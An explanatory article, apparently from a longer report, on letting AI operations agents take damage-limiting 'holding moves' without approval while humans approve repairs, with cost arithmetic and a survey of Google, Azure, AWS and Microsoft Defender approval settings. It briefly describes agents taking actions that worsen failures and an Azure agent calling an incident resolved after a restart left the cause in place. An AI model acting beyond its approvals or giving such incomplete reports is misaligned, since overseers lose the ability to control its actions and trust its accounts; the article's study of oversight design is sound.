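# Letting AI operations agents hold a failing system without approval while humans approve the repairs

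## What are holding moves and repairs?

Every company that runs an online service has incidents, which are periods when a service fails or degrades and someone must respond. At large firms that person is usually an engineer on call, who has agreed to be reachable for a fixed shift and whose phone rings when an automatic monitor detects a problem, such as too many failed requests. The engineer checks whether the problem affects users, calls in colleagues if it is serious, and works on the system until it recovers.

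*Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook for reliability engineers, describes a failure in Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' software on groups of machines (clusters). Customers in Europe could not create new clusters. A monitor paged the engineer responsible for the service at 6:41 a.m. She declared an incident 25 minutes later, and by 9:10 a dozen people had joined. At 9:56 they found a plausible cause, a corrupt software image, and at 11:59 they deleted it from the storage that supplied it. By then cluster creation in Europe had been failing for more than six hours.

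Some companies now give part of this work to an AI operations agent, software built on a language model that investigates failures in running computer systems and can act on those systems. Google's is AI Operator. According to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, it takes in an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and selects an action. It then waits a set time and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. AI Operator can act on machines only through a safety gateway, a separate program that checks every action an agent requests and can refuse it or send it to a human. Google's gateway confirms that the action targets an open incident and does a dry run before the action proceeds. The dry run helps predict the action's blast radius, which is how much of a system the action affects, or could affect if it goes wrong.

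An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a human's approval before acting. In a walkthrough from Google Cloud, the language model Gemini proposes restarting a failing job, and the restart doesn't happen until the engineer types his consent.

Under one proposed policy, an AI operations agent may take holding moves without asking but needs a human's approval for repairs. A holding move limits damage or keeps a failure from getting worse without removing the underlying fault. A repair is a change meant to remove the fault, such as a code fix, a configuration correction or a data restoration. For the policy to make sense, it must first be possible to tell the two apart while a service is failing.

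### Limiting damage and removing the fault

The distinction between holding moves and repairs is much older than AI operations agents. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* warns engineers against their first instinct in a major outage, which is to look for the root cause. They should instead make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, by diverting traffic from a broken cluster, dropping traffic or switching off subsystems. It compares this to how novice pilots learn to fly the aeroplane first and troubleshoot second. If a bug is corrupting data, perhaps beyond recovery, it may be better to freeze the whole system than to let it run. Freezing leaves the bug in place and the system of little use, but it stops further corruption.

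Engineers call nearly all such actions "mitigations", a term for anything that reduces the impact of a failure, including a hurried code fix. The term doesn't separate holding moves from repairs, as the policy must, and neither do the statistics on incidents. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined severe incidents at Microsoft. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers more often used improvised steps (22.4%), such as limiting the request rate of one heavy user. Configuration fixes made up 13.0%, and infrastructure fixes such as added capacity, restarts and traffic failover another 12.1%. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's language-model serving between April and June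 2025. About 28% needed a hotfix, and engineers eased many of the others by rerouting traffic, rebalancing machines or adding capacity.

So services often recover without anyone rewriting code. But configuration fixes and most rollbacks are repairs in the sense used here, so this doesn't establish that holding moves ended most of these incidents. Both studies also come from one company.

Leaving a fault in place can cause further failures, as happened with Google's Home speakers in 2017. On May 22 the developer on call noticed that a new version of Google Assistant was fetching certain files far too often, and he stopped the rollout at 25% of users. The team blamed a different, known bug, obtained a temporary increase in the quota that the extra traffic was exhausting, and resumed the rollout. By May 31 it had reached half of users, and complaints came in. Another quota increase seemed to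 fix the problem. On June 3 the rollout reached everyone and the errors returned. A further increase stopped them on June 4. Google counts three occasions on which mitigation stopped the impact, and concludes that the rollout should have waited until the team knew the cause. A release ends a holding move and returns the system to normal operation. Here the stop on May 22 was a good holding move, but the release came too early.

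### Freeze, shed, pin and drain

Freezing means stopping further changes. During the outage of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia in October 2025, health checks on its load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, alternated between passing and failing. Automation responded by taking capacity out of service, including some that was healthy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* records that engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy capacity back, and switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. They also disabled, worldwide, the address-management automation whose defect had started the outage, and AWS said it would fix the defect before re-enabling it. The automation was still off when the summary was published, which made this a standing hold, a holding move that is still in force.

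Shedding means refusing part of the load. In the same outage, Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs on demand, was short of machines. Engineers throttled its background work so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could get through. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 a.m., and the engineers gradually eased the throttle and cleared the backlog by 2:15 p.m. The postponed work could wait, but a shop that sheds customers may lose them.

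To pin a component is to fix it at its present version or a chosen one. The nearest case in Chen and colleagues is an incompatibility between two pieces of Microsoft's model-serving code, which engineers dealt with by returning users in specific regions to an earlier version of one of them. Returning those users to the earlier version was a rollback, and keeping them there while someone works on the incompatibility is a pin. The two are easy to confuse because a tool may do both with one command. Here, a pin keeps running copies at the version they already have, or sets the version that new copies will load, while a rollback replaces what is running with an older version.

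Draining a component means sending traffic away from it. On the last day of the Google Home trouble, the developer on call saw high error rates in one datacenter cluster and asked for a drain. The errors moved to other clusters along with the traffic, because the bottleneck was a quota unrelated to that cluster. The drain gave the team a useful clue but did not help users. It was a needless hold, meaning a holding move taken when there was no fault or when the move could not have helped.

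### Mace's generic mitigations

The closest idea to a holding move in the engineering literature is the generic mitigation, described by Jennifer Mace, a reliability engineer at Google. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) defines it as a mitigation that is useful against a wide variety of outages. Its most important property is that a team can use it before fully understanding the outage. Users suffer until something stops the damage, so if the only remedies are specific to the problem, they suffer through the whole investigation as well. Mace argues that investigations are hard to speed up, and that it is easier to build a few broad tools in advance. She therefore recommends that teams judge themselves by their time to mitigate, and that they investigate after the harm to users has stopped.

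She lists seven patterns:

- rollback, which returns the service to a known good state;
- data rollback, which does the same for data alone;
- degrade, which lets an overloaded service do less work and stay up;
- upsize, which adds copies of the service;
- block list, which refuses a harmful query or user;
- drain;
- quarantine, which isolates one unit of usage, such as an overloaded database row, so that it stops breaking the rest.

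During the Kubernetes outage, the engineers had no way to roll all images back to a known good state. Google estimates that if they had been able to do this as soon as they located the trouble, the incident would have been over by 10 a.m. To roll back, they needed to know only where the cause was.

Mace's tools still require some diagnosis. If a new software version is causing errors and the engineer drains the only site running it, the same errors will appear when the next site upgrades half an hour later, so someone has to know what kind of failure it is. Mace also warns that tools nobody has practised with will fail, and that improvising a way to degrade the service during an outage always hurts the engineers.

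Her category is wider than that of holding moves because it sorts actions only by how much the responder must know, not by what they do to the fault or how hard they are to reverse. It includes both kinds of rollback and adding capacity. Sorting by knowledge may be enough for an experienced engineer responding to a failure, but a policy that lets software take some actions without approval also has to account for their effect on the fault and how hard they are to reverse.

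### Three tests for a holding move

A holding move leaves the fault in place. You can check this by asking whether the trouble would come back if the move ended and nothing else changed.

A holding move can be undone in one bounded step that someone can name before the agent acts. The step turns one setting back and does not require rebuilding any data. Engineers may turn the setting back gradually, as AWS did with its throttles. Undoing the move does not reverse its effects on customers whom the service turned away in the meantime.

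A holding move does not need a correct diagnosis. The agent may have to know where the trouble is, or that machines are overloaded, but the move limits the damage even if the agent is wrong about the cause.

The table applies the tests to eleven actions.

| Action | Leaves the fault in place? | One bounded step undoes it? | Works without a correct diagnosis? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a rollout | Yes | Yes: resume it | Yes | Holding move |
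| Shed part of the load | Yes | Yes: lift the limit | Yes, if there is overload | Holding move |
| Pin the running version | Yes | Yes: remove the pin | Yes | Holding move |
| Drain a copy or a site | Yes | Yes: send traffic back | Yes, given the location | Holding move |
| Isolate a machine and keep it running | Yes | Yes: reconnect it | Yes, given the location | Holding move |
| Add capacity (scale up) | Usually | Usually: remove it | Yes, if there is overload | Holding move if temporary |
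| Fail over to a standby system | Yes | Only if the data on both sides still agrees | Only if the standby lacks the fault | Depends on the data |
| Restart a component | Often | No, if it held anything in memory | Often | Holding move only if it keeps no state |
| Roll back a version or configuration | No, if the guess is right | Not always | No | Repair |
| Restore data from a backup | No | No | No | Repair |
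| Correct the code or configuration | No | Sometimes | No | Repair |

Restarts are hard to classify because they work so often. Restarting became common practice because many cloud components keep little or no state, so a fresh copy is as good as the old one, according to *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018). In the AWS outage, however, restarting did discard state. The system that manages the company's physical servers had queued up more work than it could finish before the work timed out. Engineers throttled new requests and restarted some of its hosts, which emptied the queues, and the system recovered. The queues were a large part of the problem, but no single step could have restored them. Some products already let agents restart services unprompted, which differs from where the table draws the line.

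Isolating a machine counts as a holding move only while the machine keeps running with its memory and disks intact. An agent that deletes the machine and starts a replacement destroys the original and may destroy evidence.

Adding capacity can be either a holding move or a repair. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software failures, describes an incident in which a configuration change sent a backend service more traffic than it could handle, and the responders gave it more capacity. That was a repair if the backend should have been larger all along, but the same step during a temporary surge would have been a holding move.

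Failing over is like draining, but it moves traffic to a larger destination. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) points out that moving traffic achieves nothing if the bad change has already reached both the main system and the standby. Draining has the same weakness.

The table counts rollback as a repair because a successful rollback removes the fault from the running system, which is the fault that matters in an incident. Working engineers are most likely to dispute this row. One can argue that a rollback merely holds the system, because the defective version stays in the code repository and the trouble returns if someone deploys it again. Mace estimates that rollback is probably the most common generic mitigation, and it often takes little effort. But it helps only if the recent change caused the trouble, so it relies on a diagnosis in a way that a freeze does not. It is also not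 always easy to reverse. Someone can roll a script back automatically, but a change to the structure of a database may need work by hand. A rollback may undo more than the defect, and later changes can make it unsafe. One responder in *Failures and Fixes* gave up halfway through because bad data left in a cache made the old version look broken too.

### The checkout example

As an invented example, an online shop runs its checkout on 12 replicas, which are identical copies of the same program. Each replica can handle 100 requests a second, for a total of 1,200. Customers are sending 840 a second, so each replica handles 70. Someone has started rolling out a new configuration, which has reached 3 replicas. Now 8% of requests are failing, or about 67 a second.

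An AI operations agent investigates. It is 90% sure that there is a real fault and 60% sure that the push caused it. That leaves a 30% chance of a real fault with another cause, perhaps a slow payment provider, and a 10% chance of no fault, as when a partner's broken script sends malformed orders and the checkout rightly rejects them. A 10% chance of a false alarm is ordinary. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the incidents raised by monitors in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in its other services.

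The agent has four holding moves to choose from.

The agent can freeze the push. The current failures would continue, but the other nine replicas would keep the old configuration. How much this helps depends on whether the push caused the failures. If it did, all 67 failures a second come from the three replicas with the new configuration. Those replicas receive 210 requests a second, so nearly a third of their requests fail. If the push finished, the same failure rate would apply to all 840 requests a second, and about 270 would fail.

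The agent can pin the nine untouched replicas to the old configuration. Unlike the freeze, this prevents a replica that restarts by itself from loading the newest configuration it can find.

It can drain the three replicas that have the new configuration. If the push caused the failures, this stops them. The remaining nine replicas can handle 900 requests a second and must now carry 840, about 93 each. If one more drops out, capacity falls to 800 and the checkout is overloaded.

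Or it can shed load, for instance by refusing one request in ten. That would help if the payment provider were overloaded. If the configuration is at fault, the checkout turns away 84 requests a second, most of which would have succeeded, and 8% of the rest still fail.

The repairs are to roll back the configuration on the three replicas, fix the faulty setting and push it again, change the checkout code if it misreads a valid setting, and correct any orders the shop recorded wrongly during the fault.

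Rolling back three replicas looks no more drastic than draining them, and either one ends the failures if the push is the cause. If the cause lies elsewhere, the rollback discards a change that somebody wanted, and the failures continue. An agent that drains those three replicas only because the push reached them is relying on the same 60% guess about the cause, and if the guess is wrong, it has used up most of the spare capacity on a needless hold. It can do better by counting errors on each replica before draining any, since the counts show where the failures are even when the cause is unknown.

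## Why let an agent hold without asking but not repair?

The agent in the checkout example is 90% sure that something is wrong but only 60% sure what it is. It could page an engineer and wait, hold the system while it waits, or repair the system on its best guess. Under the policy, it holds the system and waits. If it only waited, orders would keep failing while the engineer wakes up, and a repair based on a wrong guess can do more harm than the delay.

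This example uses invented prices to make the argument precise. The incident costs the shop $1,000 a minute, or about 25 cents per failed request. A hold prevents 70% of that loss but costs $100 a minute in delayed changes and idle capacity, whether or not there is a fault. Approval takes 20 minutes from when the engineer is paged, which is not slow, since the engineer in Google's Kubernetes outage took 25 minutes just to declare an incident. A wrong repair, such as a "correction" that overwrites good orders, adds $60,000 to the cost of the incident.

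The 70% is roughly what draining the three replicas would achieve on average. If there is a real fault, the push is the cause two times out of three. Draining ends the failures in those cases and does nothing in the rest, for an average of 67%.

### When a hold pays

A hold costs $100 a minute, and it saves $700 a minute if there is a real fault. If p is the chance of a real fault, holding saves money on average when p × $700 is more than $100, which means p is above 1 in 7, or about 14%.

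The agent is 90% confident, so it can expect to save 0.9 × $700 − $100 = $530 a minute, or $10,600 over the 20 minutes. The length of the wait doesn't affect the threshold, because the savings and the cost both grow with each minute. The agent doesn't need to identify the cause, as long as the hold it picks stops about 70% of the damage on average. With the 11% false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues found, an alarm alone would nearly always justify a hold, although such a low threshold will also produce needless holds.

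### When an unapproved repair pays

A correct repair made without waiting for approval avoids a 20-minute delay and saves $20,000, while a wrong one costs $60,000. If q is the probability that the diagnosis is right, repairing without approval saves money on average when q × $20,000 is more than (1 − q) × $60,000, which means q must be above 60/80, or 75%.

Waiting costs less if a hold is already in force. The shop loses the remaining $300 a minute plus $100 a minute for the hold, or $8,000 over 20 minutes. The repair would then save less if it works but lose just as much if it fails, so q must exceed 60/68, or about 88%.

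The table gives the agent's expected costs up to the moment of approval, at its actual 90% and 60%.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Waits for the engineer | $18,000 |
| Holds, then waits | $7,400 |
| Repairs at once | $30,000 |
| Holds and repairs at once | $26,600 |

Holding the system and waiting for approval is by far the least harmful option. The hold also strengthens the case for requiring human approval for repairs, because it prevents most of the damage done during the wait, which is the main drawback of requiring approval.

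### Which assumptions carry the result

The threshold for an unapproved repair is the harm from a wrong repair divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from waiting. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hold if a real fault is likelier than | Repair unasked if the diagnosis is likelier to be right than | The same, with a hold in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 75% | 88% |
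| Approval takes 5 minutes | 14% | 92% | 97% |
| Approval takes an hour | 14% | 50% | 71% |
| A wrong repair costs $10,000 | 14% | 33% | 56% |
| The engineer catches only half of the wrong repairs | 14% | 60% | 79% |
| The hold stops only 20% of the damage | 50% | 75% | 77% |
| The hold costs $500 a minute | 71% | 75% | 79% |

Whether a repair should need approval depends most on how much a wrong one would cost. At 60% confidence, a repair is worth making without approval if a mistake would cost less than $30,000, or less than $12,000 with a hold in force. Wrongly rolling back three replicas would probably cost less than $12,000, so by this calculation that rollback does not need approval, but repairs that can destroy data or spread to the whole service do.

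The first row assumes that the engineer rejects every wrong repair and approves every right one. If he approves whatever the agent proposes, the gate adds 20 minutes without preventing any wrong repairs.

Finally, the arithmetic understates the value of a freeze because it assumes that damage arrives at a steady rate. Freezing the push stops none of the present failures, so the model gives it no value. But if the push is at fault, letting it finish would quadruple the failures and cost the shop another $3,000 a minute. A freeze prevents that at almost no cost.

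### How often the diagnosis is right

The best language models now seem to clear the 75% threshold. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 failures from eight public datasets. The models received the recorded measurements and logs and had to name the component at fault. Working through a general-purpose coding tool, GPT-6 Astra named the right component first in 86.7% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 87.0%. The best single run reached 88.9%. Agents built specially for this task managed only 16% to 53%, though on weaker models. One setup scored 85.6% and took 45 seconds per case, so an agent could have a diagnosis before the engineer starts investigating.

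These scores overstate how often a repair would be right, though at face value they would justify letting the agent repair without approval when no hold is in force, and would put it right at the threshold when one is. Every case had a real fault, and the researchers had screened out cases with several faults at once or with no visible evidence of the fault. Naming the component is also only part of a diagnosis. An agent that correctly blames the checkout still has to decide whether the cause is the new configuration or a bug in the code. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an analysis of 5,000 investigations by agents, found that agents that located the fault correctly often gave an incomplete account of how the failure had spread.

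Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a live test system, agents that diagnosed the failure correctly mitigated it only 68% to 89% of the time. Multiplying those rates by 87% gives 59% to 77%. This is only a rough guide because the two benchmarks used different failures and different agents, but even 77% is well below 88%. One agent needed 1.88 attempts on average when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong, and on a live shop each failed attempt could be a wrong repair.

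*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm more directly. The researchers injected faults into a test system of 41 services and counted actions that failed or made things worse. A language model that chose repairs with no check on risk did this in 21.4% of cases, and a fixed list of standard remedies in 18.3%. When the researchers added limits on risk and let the system pass decisions to a human, the rate fell to 11.2%, and the system passed on 36.5% of decisions. The unchecked model resolved 72.4% of incidents, just under the 75% threshold. The researchers assumed in their design that a wrong repair often does more harm than doing nothing, and a failed action in their count may have done no harm beyond the delay.

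These figures are all averages, but the thresholds apply to individual incidents. An agent that is right 87% of the time can still be wrong about the diagnoses it is most confident in. Letting it repair whenever its stated confidence is above 88% gives little protection unless that confidence matches how often it is right.

### Containing an incident before anyone understands it

The policy also works only if incidents can be contained before their cause is known. On-call engineers at Google and elsewhere already assume this. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* describes it as common practice to contain an incident before diagnosing it. According to Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), responders also undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

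This only partly supports the policy, because undoing a change counts as a repair here. If engineers roll back on weak evidence, they presumably expect a mistaken rollback to do little harm, and an agent could reason the same way.

In March 2023, several networking devices in a few Google datacenters failed almost at once, and data went missing in transit. The outage lasted six days and affected an estimated 70% of services to some degree. In Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues cite it under the heading "Automate your mitigations". They argue that when a clear signal shows that a particular failure is under way, software can start the mitigation that people now do by hand, and that it is sometimes better to deal with the cause after users are no longer suffering. The lesson requires a clear signal of a known failure,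 a stricter condition than the 1-in-7 threshold. It also concerns automation in general, and its mitigations include repairs.

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of them, yet nearly 80% of all the incidents ended without a code or configuration fix. Wang, Bansal and colleagues, in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a summary from Microsoft, apply the 80% only to the incidents that those bugs caused. In the full breakdown, from Satarin's slides on the 2022 paper (2023), code fixes ended 7.9% of all the incidents and configuration fixes 13.2%. That leaves 78.9%, which fits the 80% applying to all the incidents.

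Most of the 78.9% was not containment, though people often take the figure as evidence that containment is enough. Rollbacks ended 22.4% of the incidents, fixes by outside parties ended 15.8%, and 7.9% passed by themselves. Infrastructure changes (21.1%) and improvised fixes (11.8%) account for the rest, so holding moves may have ended about a third of the incidents.

Newer studies found similar or lower shares. Chen and colleagues examined generative AI incidents up to February 2024 and found that 79.4% ended without a code or configuration fix. Infrastructure and improvised fixes again made up about a third. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 incidents from 2025 and found that engineers ended 9.6% by adding capacity, 9.0% by restarting machines and 4.5% by rerouting traffic, or 23% in total. In 48%, engineers took no action beyond watching.

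Incidents that needed no action also support the policy. In Chen and colleagues' data, 19.7% of severe incidents were real failures that recovered unaided. A hasty repair would have gained little and could have done damage, while a hold would have had a small downside but reduced the harm until the service recovered.

None of these studies measured how often a hold could have stopped most of the damage for 20 minutes, which is what the policy requires of a hold. The share of incidents that holds ended is a poor guide to this. Each study recorded a single main action per incident, so a hold that limited the damage until a code fix was ready may not be counted at all. Engineers also don't always contain the damage first. In the small sample of *Failures and Fixes*, teams facing a bad deployment shipped a fix in seven incidents and used a rollback in five.

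### The cost of the hold

The first objection to the arithmetic is that the cost of a hold is not always small or known. The checkout agent's four holding moves have very different costs. If the agent sheds one request in ten, the shop refuses about 77 requests a second that would have succeeded. At 25 cents each, that is about $1,150 a minute, more than the incident costs. Even if shedding cured every other failure, the shop would refuse more requests than it had been losing. Unless the failures are about to grow, no degree of certainty about the fault makes this hold worthwhile.

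Draining the three replicas costs little as long as the other nine can handle the load with so little spare capacity. If they failed, all 840 requests a second would fail, at a cost of $12,500 a minute, or $250,000 over 20 minutes. A chance of about 4% of this would cancel the $10,600 that the agent expected to save. Walcer and colleagues recall that a risky attempt to shed load set off a cascading failure during a YouTube outage in 2016.

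The cost also depends on how long the hold lasts. In the model, an engineer arrives after 20 minutes and ends it. If the alarm was false and nobody releases the hold for eight hours, it costs $48,000, nearly as much as a wrong repair.

Walcer and colleagues advise responders to match the risk of a mitigation to the severity of the outage, so whoever chooses the mitigation needs to know both. An agent can estimate severity from the error rate, but the harm done by a freeze depends on what the frozen change was for. Delaying a new button colour does almost no harm, but delaying a security patch could do more harm than the failed orders. The agent can't tell from the error rate which of them it has stopped.

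## What may today's operations agents do without approval?

At the checkout's prices, the best agent holds the system without approval and leaves the repair to an engineer. None of the operations agents from Google, Microsoft and AWS works that way by default. Google's agent acts without approval on minor incidents. Microsoft's agent asks for approval or not depending on a setting in the customer's plan for that kind of incident. AWS's agent needs approval for every change. The closest match already in use is a security feature of Microsoft Defender, which cuts off computers and accounts that an attacker has taken over and leaves the rest to the customer's staff.

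All three operations agents may investigate without approval, which is useful on its own. In a controlled comparison at Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that showing engineers a likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. The agents' permissions differ when it comes to changing the system.

### Google decides by incident

Google defines five levels of autonomy, and each one hands one more job from people to software.

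| Level | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Monitors | Investigate, approve and carry out changes |
| 1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Approve and carry out changes |
| 2, partial | Also carries out changes | Approve each plan first |
| 3, high | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined cases | Handle novel failures that need several steps |
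| 4, full | Also plans several steps, tries another mitigation if one fails, and undoes actions that made things worse | Nothing during the incident |

AI Operator works at two of these levels. It needs a human's approval for critical operations (level 2) and carries out mitigations by itself in minor incidents (level 3). Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "critical" or "minor", so it is unclear whether the agent may take a critical action in a minor incident. Their examples of work for an agent acting alone are modest: a local capacity shortage, or a known kind of task failure that soon passes.

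The rule does not depend on whether an action removes the fault. Google's mitigation tools include draining traffic and adding capacity, which can hold a failing system without repairing it. The company's example of an answer it would grade is a rollback, which is a repair. In a minor incident, AI Operator could take any of these actions without asking, but in a serious one it might have to ask before draining a site.

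The checkout arithmetic supports the opposite rule, because a hold saves more when the incident costs more. But Google's rule has some merit. Spare capacity is often scarce during a serious incident, so a mistaken drain does more harm. Several engineers have probably joined by then too, which shortens the wait for approval. The rule is hardest to defend in the first minutes, before anyone has joined.

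An agent starts at level 2, and Google promotes it to level 3 for particular scenarios after sustained, statistically significant success at matching what human experts did in past incidents. A proposed mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the expert's exactly, down to the program and version, so "roll back" alone doesn't count. Even after promotion, Google's safety gateway can send a request back to a human if the action looks risky at that moment. AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report in how many it acted alone, or how often it was wrong when it did.

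### Azure decides by plan

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent, to companies that run services on its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. The customer chooses a mode for each incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a given kind of incident.

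The defaults are confusing because a new agent starts in Review mode but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode. The agent's setting applies only where a plan has none. A customer who keeps the defaults can therefore have an agent whose settings page shows Review but which carries out incident response plans without asking for approval.

Microsoft's advice is more cautious than its defaults. It recommends Review mode for production incidents, meaning those that affect real users, and for security alerts. It recommends Autonomous mode for test systems. It also advises customers to watch what the agent proposes for two to four weeks, then switch the cases they always approve to Autonomous.

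Permissions limit the agent as well. According to Microsoft, a new agent can only read until the customer grants it a role. It can then run almost any command in Azure's command line that the role allows. It can restart services, resize machines, update running applications and give other accounts new access rights. Microsoft blocks all delete and remove commands in both modes, along with every command to Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys. The agent also can't modify anything the customer has locked as read-only.

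These blocks sort actions by command, so they stop some dangerous repairs and miss others. For example, an agent can overwrite good orders in the checkout's database without deleting any Azure resources. The blocks also don't distinguish between permitted commands that add temporary capacity and those that change a faulty setting.

In Review mode, the checkout agent would need approval even to drain three replicas. In Autonomous mode, it could drain them and page an engineer, but it could also go on to a repair based on an uncertain diagnosis. Whether it did would depend on its judgement and on any instructions the customer wrote into the plan.

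One of Microsoft's examples shows why the difference between a holding move and a repair matters even when the action is harmless. At 3:47 a.m., an application's memory use is at 94% after climbing for two hours with no recent deployment. The agent has a record of a restart solving the same problem before, and proposes another. Someone approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The cause is probably still there, since the problem has already come back once. The restart held the system, but the engineer who reads the report in the morning has no reason to look for a fault.

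A customer could come close to the hold/repair policy by using permissions in an unusual way. Microsoft explains that an agent in Autonomous mode asks a user for temporary access when it lacks permission for an action. If a customer left the agent in that mode and granted it only the permissions it needs for holding moves, it would hold without asking but request access for each repair, so each repair would in effect need a person's approval. Customers can also set rules that allow, refuse or require approval for individual tools, and these override the mode.

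The customer would have to list the holding moves, and some commands would be hard to classify because a single command that updates a running application can change the number of copies, pin a version or correct a setting.

### AWS asks every time

AWS DevOps Agent started out investigating incidents. It looks for the cause and writes a mitigation plan, with steps to end the incident, check that the steps worked and undo them if they didn't. AWS's examples of what the agent may recommend mix holding actions with repairs: rolling back a code change, raising a limit on requests, adding capacity. For faults in code, AWS describes a route in which a separate coding agent writes the fix and a developer must approve it before it goes live.

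Since 25 August 2026 the agent has been able to carry out changes itself. Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The feature is off until the customer registers a role for the agent and switches agent actions on. The ready-made role permits nearly everything except managing identities and credentials. But AWS treats the role as the upper limit on what the agent may do, and an operator must approve every change each time. The approval produces temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources.

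AWS also limits the agent to a list of operations it may request. The agent refuses some actions even if the role permits them and the operator approves them. It won't delete resources, alter the boundaries on its own permissions, or start a new service with a role attached, which could indirectly widen its access.

In the first of two trials, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included restoring the rule, but could not carry it out because adding a firewall rule wasn't on AWS's list. In the second trial, a network route was missing, and the agent asked to add it. Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Both actions were repairs, so in this respect AWS already follows the proposed policy of letting the agent make repairs only with human approval.

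AWS's rule departs from the policy on holds by requiring the same approval for them as for repairs. In the checkout example, the agent couldn't even freeze the configuration push while the engineer was waking up. The rule protects well against a wrong repair, but it leaves the customer exposed to the failure for the whole wait.

The rule may have changed since. In December 2026 AWS released AWS Ops Agent as the successor to DevOps Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president, said the new agent can review changes before they go live and help investigate and resolve issues. It is unclear from this description whether an operator must still approve each change.

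### Defender contains and staff repair

Microsoft Defender XDR is a security product that gathers signals from a customer's computers, user accounts, email and applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature takes holding moves on customers' live systems without approval while an attack is going on, and leaves the repairs to people. The feature isn't an AI operations agent in the sense used here, because it deals with attackers instead of failures. Microsoft also attributes its decisions to correlated signals and AI models, which need not include a language model.

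The software first combines signals from different sources into a single incident, so that it doesn't act on one suspicious event alone. It then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It has several ways to do this:

- It can contain a device by blocking communication with it.
- It can isolate a device, which cuts off the device's network connections except those to security services.
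- It can disable a user account, both in the company's own directory and in Microsoft's cloud directory if the two are linked.
- It can contain a user, which temporarily stops an account from spreading the attack to protected devices or encrypting their files remotely.
- It can lock a user out of SAP, the business software, when an attacker is manipulating financial processes.

All of these pass the three tests for a holding move. The malicious program stays on the isolated laptop, and the attacker still knows the stolen password. Reconnecting the device or re-enabling the account takes one step. The software has to identify which device or account the attacker is using, but it doesn't have to work out how he got in or what he planned to do next.

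Staff do the remaining work of investigating, removing the attacker's programs and bringing the devices and accounts back into use. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident's page, or from a central list of actions once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating.

Isolation is the newest of these actions, and Microsoft has put several limits on it. It covers only workstations that already run Defender's device protection, and customers can name services that should keep working during isolation. Staff can release a device at any time. Isolation also ends automatically after a set period, so that a forgotten hold doesn't keep someone from working indefinitely, but if nobody has cleaned the device by then, the attacker's program gets its connection back.

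The restriction to workstations matters most when comparing Defender with operations agents. Isolating a laptop stops one person's work, but isolating a server that runs a checkout could stop every sale. Defender is therefore good evidence that software can take holding moves without approval when they affect only one workstation, but much weaker evidence about shared systems, where operations agents do most of their work.

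Microsoft says that it isolates a device only on a verdict that it keeps at 99% precision. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, so about one isolation in a hundred would affect a device that no attacker had compromised. The figure comes from Microsoft's own announcement of the feature, which doesn't give the number of isolations it is based on or explain how Microsoft established which ones were mistaken. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender missed or caught late because it was waiting for more evidence. For attack disruption as a whole, Microsoft claims only a high signal-to-noise ratio, without a number.

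Even so, 99% is far stricter than the 14% at which a hold becomes worthwhile in the checkout example. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since 14% is the minimum for a single decision and 99% is an average over many, but the gap is wide. Microsoft gives a reason for caution, acknowledging that security teams hesitate over automatic action because of its possible impact. If a company cuts off a customer's staff by mistake, the customer will soon turn the feature off, and the checkout calculation does not account for that.

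Microsoft's main example is an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Two of Defender's detectors raised alerts in the same second, at 9:23:20. Defender chose to isolate the computer at 9:25:02, and it was off the network at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alerts. The decision took 102 of those seconds. A 20-minute wait for approval would have given the attacker about ten times as long.

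Microsoft observed no further malicious activity, and the analyst who picked up the case found the computer already contained. But time in this example is counted from the first alert, and by Microsoft's timeline the attacker's second program had already begun to run by then. Nobody can know what that program would have done with another 20 minutes. This is also a single case, which Microsoft chose.

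### Reversible actions and earned trust

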